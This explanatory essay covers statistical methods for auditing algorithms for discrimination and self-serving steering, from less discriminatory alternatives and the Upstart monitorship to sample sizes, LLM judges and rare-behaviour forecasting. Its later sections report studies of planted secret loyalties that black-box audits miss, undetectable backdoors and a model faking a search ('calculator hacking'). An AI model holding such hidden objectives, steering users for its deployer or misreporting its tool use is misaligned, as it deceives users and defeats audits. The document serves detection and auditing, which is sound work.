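Someone who looks for a less harmful alternative after the fact can find one too easily. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show that if no two applicants are identical, a rule always exists that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no gap between groups on another. The rule approves only the applicants who repaid in the first dataset and everyone in the second. It beats any real model on the available figures but would be useless for new applicants.

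A court would reject a rule that crude, but it is hard to distinguish clearly from ordinary machine learning. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past applicant, also makes no errors on the data it learned from. Developers guard against this by testing models on data held back from training, but there may be no such data left by the time a dispute reaches court.

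Laufer and colleagues conclude that a definition of an LDA can't be purely numerical. They would ask whether it is reasonable to expect the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap. A court applying this standard should be more sceptical of a complicated alternative to a simple model, because complicated models can memorise their data more easily.

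Hindsight is at least as misleading in investment advice. Anyone can build a recommender that would have put every client into last year's best fund, and an honest firm's recommender will look self-serving by comparison.

An honest search can also look dishonest, because the model that seems fairest on one set of people often isn't the fairest on another. Laufer and colleagues retrained models on random resamples of their training data and, from each batch of 100, chose the one with the smallest gap between groups on a separate set of people. For random forests on a census dataset, this reduced the gap on new data by about one percentage point and made the models slightly more useful. But the chosen model was the fairest of the hundred only 37 percent of the time. On a smaller German dataset, the search made no reliable difference and rarely picked the fairest model.

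A firm's files will therefore often contain a rejected model that later proves fairer than the one it released. This counts against the firm only if it could have known at the time that the rejected model was fairer.

### How hard the search is

A lender may argue that narrowing the gap in approval rates between two groups always reduces accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is unavoidable. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect model approves exactly those 140 people, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points. To close the gap without approving anyone who would default, the lender must reject 20 people in the first group who would repay. It then approves 120 of the 140 people who would repay, or about 86 percent.

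One way to score a model is to subtract the share of defaulters it approves from the share of good applicants it approves. In this example, any model that scores 0.86 or less has an alternative with no gap and at least the same score. Laufer and colleagues think most real models are not accurate enough to reach the point where the trade-off between score and gap begins. However, it may not be possible to build the alternative in practice, since the calculation assumes that somebody knows who will repay.

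A less harmful alternative may also be hard to find. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in general, even for a firm with full information about the population. No known method solves every NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

NP-hardness is a weaker excuse than it sounds because it concerns only the worst cases, and Gillis and colleagues' program often finished within minutes. Laufer and colleagues also prove that a firm with full information can efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model. If a court ignores improvements below some small size, such a firm can't blame the difficulty of the search for missing a larger one. But a real firm has only a sample of the population, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

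### What one more model is worth

Many firms can't search a whole class of models, but they can keep retraining and choose the fairest result. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, work out when such a firm may stop. The firm first fixes a training procedure with some randomness, such as a random choice of training records. It keeps only the models that meet its business needs and measures the gap between groups for each. It may stop when the expected improvement from the next model is worth less than the cost of training it.

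If the smallest gap so far is u, then

expected gain = p · μ

where p is the chance that the next model has a gap below u, and μ is the average improvement when it does. The firm knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. A gap can't fall below zero, so μ is at most u.

The ceiling on p is harder to derive. Every model the procedure could produce can be ranked from 0 (the fairest) to 1, so that each new model has a uniformly random rank. If the best rank so far is v, the chance that the next model beats it is v. The firm can't see v, which may be high even after many models if the firm has been unlucky.

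Hays and colleagues limit this risk with an argument that resembles a series of fair bets. A gambler picks a number θ between 0 and 1 and bets a dollar that the first model's rank will be at least θ. The chance of winning is 1 − θ, so a fair bet pays 1/(1 − θ) dollars. The gambler stakes all the winnings on the next model in the same way, and so on. After t models the gambler has 1/(1 − θ)ᵗ dollars if v is at least θ, and nothing otherwise. A gambler who spreads the first dollar evenly over all values of θ has

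∫₀ᵛ dθ / (1 − θ)ᵗ = [(1 − v)^(−(t − 1)) − 1] / (t − 1)

This fortune grows large only if v stays high for a long time. Because every bet is fair, the chance that the fortune ever exceeds 1/α dollars is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. Setting the fortune equal to 1/α and solving for v gives the ceiling, for two or more models:

p ≤ 1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With α = 0.05, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the ceiling holds at every point in the search. After 60 models, (t − 1)/α + 1 is 1,181, and raising that to the power −1/59 gives about 0.887. The chance that the next model is better is at most 1 − 0.887, or about 0.113. If the smallest gap so far is 5 percentage points, the expected gain from the next model is at most 0.113 × 0.05, or about 0.006.

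| Models trained | Ceiling on the chance that the next is better | Ceiling on the expected gain, if the best gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 2.2 points |
| 60 | 11.3% | 0.57 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.37 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.05 points |

These ceilings are cautious. Before the search begins, the chance that the 61st model will be the best so far is only 1 in 61. A firm that had committed to exactly 60 models could use a 95 percent ceiling of 4.9 percent. The ceiling of 11.3 percent is higher because it lets the firm stop at any time. With the lower ceiling, a firm could keep checking its results and stop when they happened to look good.

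A firm can lower the upper bound on μ, the average improvement, by making more assumptions. For example, if very fair models are at least as rare as slightly less fair ones, μ is at most half of u.

The firm still has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth. If each model costs $100 to train, the ceiling after 60 models justifies stopping only if the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at about $180 or less. A regulator can use the same arithmetic to question a firm's decision to stop. In Hays and colleagues' experiments, each model cost about $0.00004, so a lender with models that small could hardly cite cost as a reason to stop.

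### How the rule performed

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about incomes, employment in Alabama and mortgages in New York. They used three common types of model and compared approval rates (or their equivalent) for white and non-white people. The highest and lowest gaps often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. A lender could therefore often narrow the gap considerably while losing little accuracy.

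A single lender would probably see less variation, because the researchers pooled models trained on 45 different samples. The standard deviation of the gap was only 1 to 2 points in eight of the nine combinations of data and model type.

In every combination, the gain from another model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several it was tiny after fewer than ten. The researchers could calculate this because they had trained 5,000 models on each sample and knew each model's true gap. A firm would have only the ceiling, which after 60 models still allows a gain of more than half a point if the best gap is 5 points. Firms following the rule would generally train tens of models more than they needed, and the rule was more wasteful on the mortgage data. The figure of 60 comes from these datasets and small models, so a regulator shouldn't adopt it as a standard.

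A firm measures each model's gap on a sample of people, so the model with the smallest measured gap has usually got there partly by luck. The 95 percent guarantee also depends on the assumption that luck shrinks the measured gap of each new best model at least as much as it shrank that of the model it replaces.

When Hays and colleagues used the true gaps, the ceiling almost never failed. When they used gaps measured on samples, it should have failed in at most 5 percent of searches, but it failed in up to 38 percent with ordinary training methods and up to 48 percent with methods designed to reduce disparities. On the mortgage data it never failed with ordinary methods.

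The researchers attribute the failures to their simulation, which drew repeatedly from a fixed pool of models, and they expect the assumption to hold in practice. They may be right, but an auditor should want to see the rule tested on a lender's own data before relying on the 95 percent figure.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate applies only to models that the chosen procedure could produce, not to models that use other data or features, predict a different target or come from another training method. A firm can widen the search by letting the procedure choose at random among several algorithms and settings. It can also narrow the search so much that the result is known in advance, for instance by changing only the random seed of a method whose results hardly vary. An auditor should examine the procedure before looking at the number of models.

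Developers also tend to use early results to adjust the next model. The proof doesn't cover this, because it requires every model to be an independent draw from the same procedure.

A ceiling of 0.57 points on the gain from the next model still allows ten more models to gain 5.7 points in total, which is more than the entire gap in the example. The certificate supports a decision to stop paying for more models, but much fairer ones may still exist.

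Hays and colleagues see the certificate as one part of a larger review. Once it shows that further retraining would help little, the firm can put its effort into other parts of the process. A regulator might even criticise a firm for training a million models when a hundred would have achieved nearly as much.

### Showing from outside that a better model exists

An outsider who suspects that a firm stopped searching too early can rarely afford to train a rival model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that a better model exists without building it.

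For models of a given size trained on a given amount of data, the lowest achievable prediction error at each size of gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model far above the curve can reduce its gap without making worse predictions, but a model on the curve can't. Tracing the curve for a large model would normally require training many large models.

Cen and colleagues derive a formula for the curve. In this formula, a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The outsider trains small models with different penalties for unequal outcomes and fits the formula's seven constants to the results, which could take as few as seven models. The outsider then enters the size of the firm's model and training set to estimate the curve for models like the firm's.

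The firm would have to supply test data, a small sample of its training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Judges may be more willing to order these disclosures than access to the model itself.

The evidence for the method is still limited. Cen and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 20 inputs, and varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The formula fit the results well, but it also fit well with other constants, which might give different answers for a much larger model. If the extrapolation is sound, the method should understate how far a firm's model is from the best achievable, which makes the estimate conservative. Nobody knows whether a court would accept such evidence as proof, but it might at least help a claimant obtain more data from the firm.

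### The Upstart dispute

Two sides can also disagree about whether an alternative is good enough, even when both can examine it. Upstart is an online lending platform whose machine-learning model uses unconventional data, including borrowers' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that using these data could lead to discrimination. The three agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor to test the model and publish its findings.

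Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of the monitor's four reports, found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 percent of white applicants' rate, the monitor's threshold for starting a search for a less harmful model. The monitor found an alternative that would have reduced the disparity and would probably have been viable. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could only recommend that the company apply the same methods to later versions. Any search that takes longer than the time between updates will have this problem.

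Upstart later adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), explains that the exception was the test for whether an alternative performs as well as the existing model. The monitor estimated the range in which the existing model's performance was likely to fall, which it called the Uncertainty Interval, and treated any alternative inside that range as equivalent. Upstart instead measured the difference in performance between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference.

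The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose the existing model scores 0.700 on some measure of accuracy, with an interval from 0.690 to 0.710, and the alternative scores 0.695. The monitor would accept the alternative. But both scores come from the same applicants, so chance affects them in much the same way, and the 0.005 difference might be uncertain by only 0.002. Upstart would therefore conclude that the alternative is less accurate.

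Upstart's comparison is the better test of which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show that the difference matters in practice, which was the monitor's concern. The existing model also had an advantage, because its developers had optimised it for the measure used in the comparison. Relman Colfax warned that a lender insisting on exact equality may rarely if ever adopt an alternative, however elaborate its search.

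The monitor's test has its own flaw, since a lender that is less certain how well its model performs must accept alternatives that perform worse. Setting a limit on lost performance before the search would avoid both difficulties, and Relman Colfax reports that some lenders already do this. Upstart objected that its business depends on lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor wasn't persuaded but conceded that a court might take a stricter view.

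According to Upstart's announcement of the final report, the company offered its own alternative, which it claimed could substantially reduce approval disparities. The monitor did not validate the claim. A lender that reports finding no viable alternative may have found several and rejected them under a strict definition of "viable".

### A less self-serving alternative

Auditors could adapt the idea of a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) to steering. A less self-serving alternative would be a model that meets customers' other needs, such as speed and clarity, equally well but sends fewer of them to a worse product that earns the deployer more.

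Suppose a firm's recommender puts 700 of 1,000 test clients into the firm's own funds, and its recommendations are worth 4.90 to clients on average. An auditor trains an alternative on a similar budget. It puts 450 clients into the firm's funds, and its recommendations are worth 4.97 on average. The alternative moves 280 clients from the firm's funds to a rival's and 30 the other way. Inaccuracy alone would not obviously explain why the original's mistakes favour the firm so heavily.

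The auditor has good evidence of avoidable steering without knowing what caused it. The cause could be a revenue term in the objective, a proxy for the firm's margin, an outdated price or a habit learned from sales staff. As with a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), the auditor must show that the alternative model's improvement holds for clients whose data was not used to build it.

Retraining a large language model 60 times would be too expensive for most deployers, but trying 60 prompts on the same model would not. Hays and colleagues suggest using their rule to certify a search over randomly chosen prompts. The rule works for any measure of harm between 0 and 1, such as the share of clients whom a chatbot sends to a worse fund that earns the firm more. If the best of 60 prompts still misdirects 5 percent of clients, another prompt can be expected to help at most 0.57 percent of clients.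 An outsider may find an alternative already on the market, such as a competitor's chatbot that gives equally useful answers with less steering.

A failed search is much weaker evidence. The firm whose database lists an outdated, higher price for a rival's fund could retrain its recommender 1,000 times on that database, and every version would prefer the firm's own fund. The firm could truthfully certify that further retraining would achieve almost nothing, even though correcting one number would end the steering. A search would fail for the same reason if every candidate learned from the same biased sales conversations.

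The choice of performance measure can also cause a search to miss a less harmful model. If a firm requires any replacement to predict past sales as accurately as the current model, a recommender that doesn't steer clients may fail, because past sales include the results of past steering. Upstart's measure was at least relevant to whether borrowers would repay, whereas a firm's sales record is a poor guide to what its clients needed.

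Even a complete search with the right measure would not prove that a model contains no self-serving factor. A recommender might use the firm's margin only to choose between funds that are worth exactly the same to the client. No alternative model could serve clients better, so the search would find nothing even though the formula includes the margin.

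## How many tests it takes to exclude rare steering

A deployer that can't prove its model contains no self-serving factor may still be able to show that the factor rarely matters, for example that the model steers in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. The number of tests needed to support such a claim depends on the kind of steering. A model might occasionally recommend a clearly worse fund, or it might slightly favor the firm in many close choices.

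### The rule of three

Suppose a model steers in a fraction p of conversations, and a test always reveals it. One randomly chosen conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the highest p that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

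p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the rate, known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a suspected side effect never appeared in a trial, and the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975. Other confidence levels need only a different constant, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

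Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. By that arithmetic, a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day could pass the audit and still steer 1,000 of them. Lowering that number to one conversation a day would take about 30 million clean tests.

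A deployer whose model is well within the limit can also fail under this rule. A model that steers in 1 conversation in 20,000 has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to support the original claim. A firm that discards the failure and restarts the count will eventually get a run without failures by luck.

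Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift an auditor's belief between two possible failure rates. The test has 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it cuts the odds by only about a quarter.

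### Slight steering in many conversations

Now suppose a chatbot chooses between two funds that are about equally good, and a self-serving factor raises the share of recommendations for the firm's fund from 50 to 51 percent. No single answer looks wrong, so the auditor has no failures to count. The auditor has to compare two sets of trials, one with the suspected factor and one without it. The number needed in each set is about

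n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift.

| Share of recommendations for the firm's fund | Trials in each set |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% to 50.5% | 157,000 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of trials needed. Slight steering can affect more people than rare steering. If all 10 million daily conversations involved a choice like this, a one-percentage-point shift would change 100,000 recommendations a day, although each change would do the customer little harm.

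If the auditor runs 39,200 trials in each set and measures no difference between them, the 95 percent confidence interval still includes shifts of up to 0.7 percentage points in either direction.

Matched pairs can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the factor changes the answer toward the firm in 3 percent of pairs and away from it in 2 percent. About 3,900 pairs are then enough to detect the net shift of one percentage point. This advantage disappears if the model's answers vary so much from run to run that the two halves of a pair often disagree even without the factor.

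Testing for many interests raises the required number of trials further. An auditor who checks 20 products for favouritism, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by 20, which raises the number of trials needed to detect a one-point shift from 39,200 to about 75,000 in each set. If every product needs its own comparison, the whole audit takes about 3 million trials. The same correction roughly doubles the number of conversations required under the rule of three, but one set of conversations can serve for all 20 products if the auditor checks each conversation for every product.

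### Tests that resemble real use

All these figures assume that the tests are independent draws from the conversations the model will have in use. An auditor who asks 300 questions 100 times each has run 30,000 tests. But if steering depends mainly on the question, those tests give little more information than 300 would, and the upper limit on the steering rate is closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

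Language models' failures tend to cluster in this way. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models many versions of the same school math problems with different names and numbers. On one problem, about 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came when a particular fraction was 2/7.

Repeating a question can still reveal behavior that a single answer misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them when asked once, using its most likely wording. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. An auditor therefore needs both many questions and some repetition.

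A narrow activation condition is a more serious problem. Suppose a bank's chatbot steers every customer who has just sold a house and nobody else, and these customers account for 1 conversation in 1,000. A random sample of 30,000 real conversations would include about 30 with these customers. An auditor who invented 30,000 conversations without thinking of house sales would find no steering, however many more they wrote. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a theoretical result that some deliberately planted behaviors can't be found with any feasible amount of testing.

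Replaying real conversations removes much of the guesswork. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations from an existing ChatGPT model, removes the last answer and has the new model write its own. The new model is also unlikely to identify the replay as a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and nearly all traditional evaluations.

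Williams and colleagues used the replays to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but the error was much larger for "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay system and the live one. Realistic questions are therefore not enough if the rest of the test differs from the system customers use.

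Even a very large sample can miss rare behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a search for new types of misbehavior in about 700,000 answers sampled from real use after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers assumed that they would notice a type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. They could therefore exclude only types more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three, which assumes that the search notices every case, would have given about 1 in 230,000. The paper also warns that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays (the chance is about 10 percent).

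Outside auditors rarely have real conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection recorded in 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That accuracy may be good enough for a general chatbot, but WildChat is unlikely to contain many questions about a particular bank's pensions, so an auditor would have to get those from the bank.

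### When the detector makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the auditor can recognise steering on sight. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to an audit that finds no steering. With thousands of conversations to check, auditors usually rely on another language model to flag the suspicious ones.

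Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of steered answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones, and the chatbot steers in 1 answer in 1,000. Of 100,000 answers, 100 contain steering, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean answers. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 percent, are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = s · r / [s · r + f · (1 − r)]

where s is the share of steered answers the detector catches, f is the share of clean answers it flags, and r is the steering rate. A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged answers and raise the share to about 91 percent, but only if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. Two language models may well misread the same answers.

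Real detectors are much less accurate than this. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, had models produce ten kinds of covert influence on demand, including commercial manipulation, political manipulation and false authority. They mixed the results with clean answers in equal numbers and asked other models to judge them. The judges had to decide whether an answer was manipulative without knowing which kinds to look for. The last column below applies the formula to their average error rates, for a case in which 1 answer in 1,000 is manipulative:

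| Judge | Manipulative answers missed | Clean answers flagged | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 0.1% |

Naming the kind of manipulation cut GPT-5.4's misses to 18 percent, but it still flagged 11 percent of clean answers. At that rate of manipulation, more than 99 percent of its alarms would still be false. Giving it all ten definitions at once also cut its misses to 18 percent, but doubled its false alarms to 21 percent.

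Some of these errors may come from the labels, because an answer can contain a kind of manipulation the researchers didn't intend. Newer models may also be better judges, although GPT-5.4 wasn't clearly better than GPT-4.1. But the manipulation was overt and confined to a single answer, so real cases would probably be harder to spot.

A detector's misses also raise the upper bound given by the rule of three from 3/n to 3/(s · n), where n is the number of tests and s is the share of steered answers the detector catches. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and no hint about what to look for, excluding a steering rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 41,000 tests instead of 30,000. The judge would wrongly flag about 4,100 of those answers, and people would have to read them all before anyone could conclude that the run showed no steering.

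False alarms matter less when the auditor compares trials with and without the suspected factor, because they should be about equally common in both sets. The auditor then only needs to know whether alarms are more frequent when the factor is present. With the 99 percent detector and steering in 1 answer in 1,000, this takes about 170,000 answers in each set. The comparison fails if the detector reacts to the factor itself, for instance by flagging any answer that mentions the firm.

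### Combining evidence from many answers

A hidden intention might leave a trace too faint to see in one answer but visible across many. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, looks for such traces with a base model, which is a language model that hasn't yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. The base model calculates how probable an answer is after each of two descriptions of the assistant that wrote it:

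score = log P(answer | assistant with a secret intention) − log P(answer | ordinary assistant)

A positive score favours the secret intention. Amram adds up the scores of 30 answers to different questions.

In the main experiment, Amram instructed a small model to secretly want to harm the user but to act helpful and honest, because the situation gave it no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives back too much change. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious. With sets of 30 answers, the base model ranked a random set from the secretly harmful model above a random set from an ordinary one with probability 0.94. GPT-4.1, asked directly which assistant had written the answers, scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. The model that had written them scored 0.36.

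The traces appeared even though the model had no chance to act on its intention. If objectives learned in training left similar traces, an auditor might detect such an objective without ever finding the condition that activates it. This is uncertain, because Amram's models received their intentions as instructions, and black-box audits have largely missed narrow loyalties that researchers trained into models.

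The method also needs a list of suspected intentions. When Amram gave the base model six options, one of which was no special instruction, it identified the right one from 30 answers 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. A vaguer description, of an assistant with some hidden intention, worked just as well on the secretly harmful model. But it also picked out a model whose instructions openly told it to love owls, so it was mostly detecting the presence of any special instructions. Most commercial chatbots have special instructions, so a bank's auditor would have to describe the suspected favouritism specifically.

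The auditor also can't set the threshold for an alarm from a good ranking alone. Amram found that the raw scores overstate the evidence. Correcting them requires samples from the audited model under each suspected intention.

### Better than random sampling

An auditor can run fewer tests by focusing on the cases most likely to show steering, then weighting the result by how common those cases are. Suppose retired people make up 1 percent of a bank's customers. If 3,000 conversations with retired customers show no steering, the steering rate among them is at most 1 in 1,000, so steering of retired customers adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate. An auditor sampling all customers at random would need 300,000 clean conversations to set a limit that low. But testing only retired customers doesn't measure steering among the other 99 percent.

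Importance sampling is a general version of this idea. The auditor tests suspicious cases more often than they occur in real use and gives each result a smaller weight to compensate:

weight = how often the case occurs in real use / how often it occurs in the test

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent would take roughly 10 million random samples. Kim and colleagues use early failures to learn which inputs to test more often. Their method needed up to 156 times fewer samples than random testing for an equally precise estimate, although they tried it only on mathematics problems. The method needs some failures to learn from, and they left out the combinations of model and problem that produced too few. An auditor trying to show that an honest model doesn't steer would also have too few failures for the method to learn from.

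Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. An auditor could use the same method to push a chatbot toward the firm's products and estimate how often the unaltered chatbot would recommend them. The auditor would need access to the model's internals. Each estimate also covers only one question, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

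*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only questions and answers. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the results and searches for similar prompts that do at least as badly, the results after four stages represent the worst 1 in 10,000. The method needs a score that rises with severity, which for steering could be the amount a recommendation costs the customer. Eshra and colleagues tested it on excessively long and repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. But a formula generates the prompts from random numbers, so the probabilities don't estimate how often customers would see the behavior.

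Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can find failures quickly but doesn't measure how often they occur. Kaur shows that a failed attack is informative only if it would probably have worked on a bad model and not on a good one. If an attack works on 90 percent of steering models and 10 percent of honest ones, one failure cuts the odds of steering by a factor of nine. If it works on 90 percent of both, a failure is no evidence. Instructing a chatbot to promote the bank's fund has this problem, because many honest chatbots would also obey.

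### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in testing. They measure the probability that each test question produces the unwanted behavior, even when the answer the model gave is acceptable. Where they can, they read this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, because repeated sampling would take a lot of computation.

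They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of questions. They assume that −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n, where p is the probability for the worst question in n. They fit the line to the ten worst questions and extend it. Suppose the worst question in 100 produces steering once in a million answers, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. Extending the line gives about 1 in 460 for the worst question in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

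In one set of forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases. They checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. The largest of these deployments was far smaller than that of a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day.

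The method assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as real ones, and that the worst cases in the sample follow the same pattern as the much rarer ones. The second assumption might hold if steering gradually becomes more likely as questions get closer to the firm's interests. It would fail for a chatbot that steers only after one exact phrase, because the probabilities for all the other questions couldn't be used to predict that behavior.

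## Whether knowing the suspected beneficiary or checking the data helps

An auditor checking a deployer's chatbot for steering already knows the likely beneficiary, the deployer, and may also be able to read the conversations the chatbot was trained on. Either advantage could shorten the search for a rare behavior that random testing would probably miss. A 2026 study of a planted political loyalty measured the effect of each.

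### A planted loyalty to a politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger gave a secret loyalty to one politician to three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The models encouraged users who wanted to take extreme action that would help the politician. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants.

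Each version encouraged the user in about 70 percent of 200 new conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5 percent of conversations about the same politician that didn't meet it, and at most 1 percent of conversations about other politicians.

The researchers then audited the models with increasing amounts of knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the highest, the auditor knew both the politician and the activation condition. At every level they tried five techniques:

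- asking the model directly
- writing the start of its answer
- writing the start of its private notes
- having it continue raw text
- having it write the user's side of the conversation

Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level, so each cell below covers 150 answers:

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
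| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The activation condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The politician | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| The politician and the condition | 7 | 20 | 25 |

Knowing only the condition led to no detections, while knowing the politician led to some for every model. The best result for any single technique when the politician was known was 5 detections in 30 answers (17 percent), when the researchers questioned the middle model directly.

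Part of this jump may come from the scoring. An answer counted only if it correctly identified the politician, the condition and the behavior, and an auditor who knew the politician could put the name in the question. The samples are also small. By the rule of three, no detections in 30 answers is consistent with a true detection rate of up to 10 percent.

The detection rates are low, but they are measured per answer rather than per audit. Once the auditor knew the politician, every model revealed its loyalty in at least five of 150 answers, and one genuine admission would be enough to start an investigation. Recognising a genuine admission is harder, because models questioned this way often invent secret loyalties. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across the whole study, and only 71 held up when the researchers checked by hand. They could check because they had planted the loyalty themselves.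 A real auditor would have to test each confession by simulating the condition it describes.

### Untrained models that looked loyal

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that plays the user in long conversations. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. At the three lowest levels, the loyalty never appeared. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the three models showed the loyalty in 40, 50 and 40 percent of conversations.

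But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations before any loyalty training. In their post about the study, the researchers say this is unsurprising because weaker models often help with whatever the user asks. In one conversation, the untrained model first advised against violence, then gave in after Petri replied that its ideas were too weak.

An auditor can distinguish loyalty from general compliance by changing the beneficiary. The researchers repeated the five techniques on the middle model with four other politicians' names, using 50 answers for each name. They detected the behavior in 18 percent of answers for the real beneficiary and in 4 to 8 percent for the others. With samples this small, the gap between 18 and 8 percent could be chance, but the rate for the real beneficiary was higher than for any of the other four. Petri's scores for the real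 beneficiary also differed from those for the others on three of four measures. When Petri was given the politician's name but not the condition, its scores showed no meaningful difference.

The same comparison works on commercial models when the suspected beneficiary is their maker. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models read a post tagged with a company's name and estimate the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Some models gave higher estimates when the tag named their own maker, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 percent lower when the tag named Google. Knowing the suspected beneficiary gives an auditor a comparison to run, but the result can still contradict the suspicion.

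A bank's auditor should therefore test both the finished chatbot and the underlying model without the bank's training. If both push customers toward whichever product is mentioned first, the bank's products will do well in any conversation that mentions them first, but the bank's training won't be the cause.

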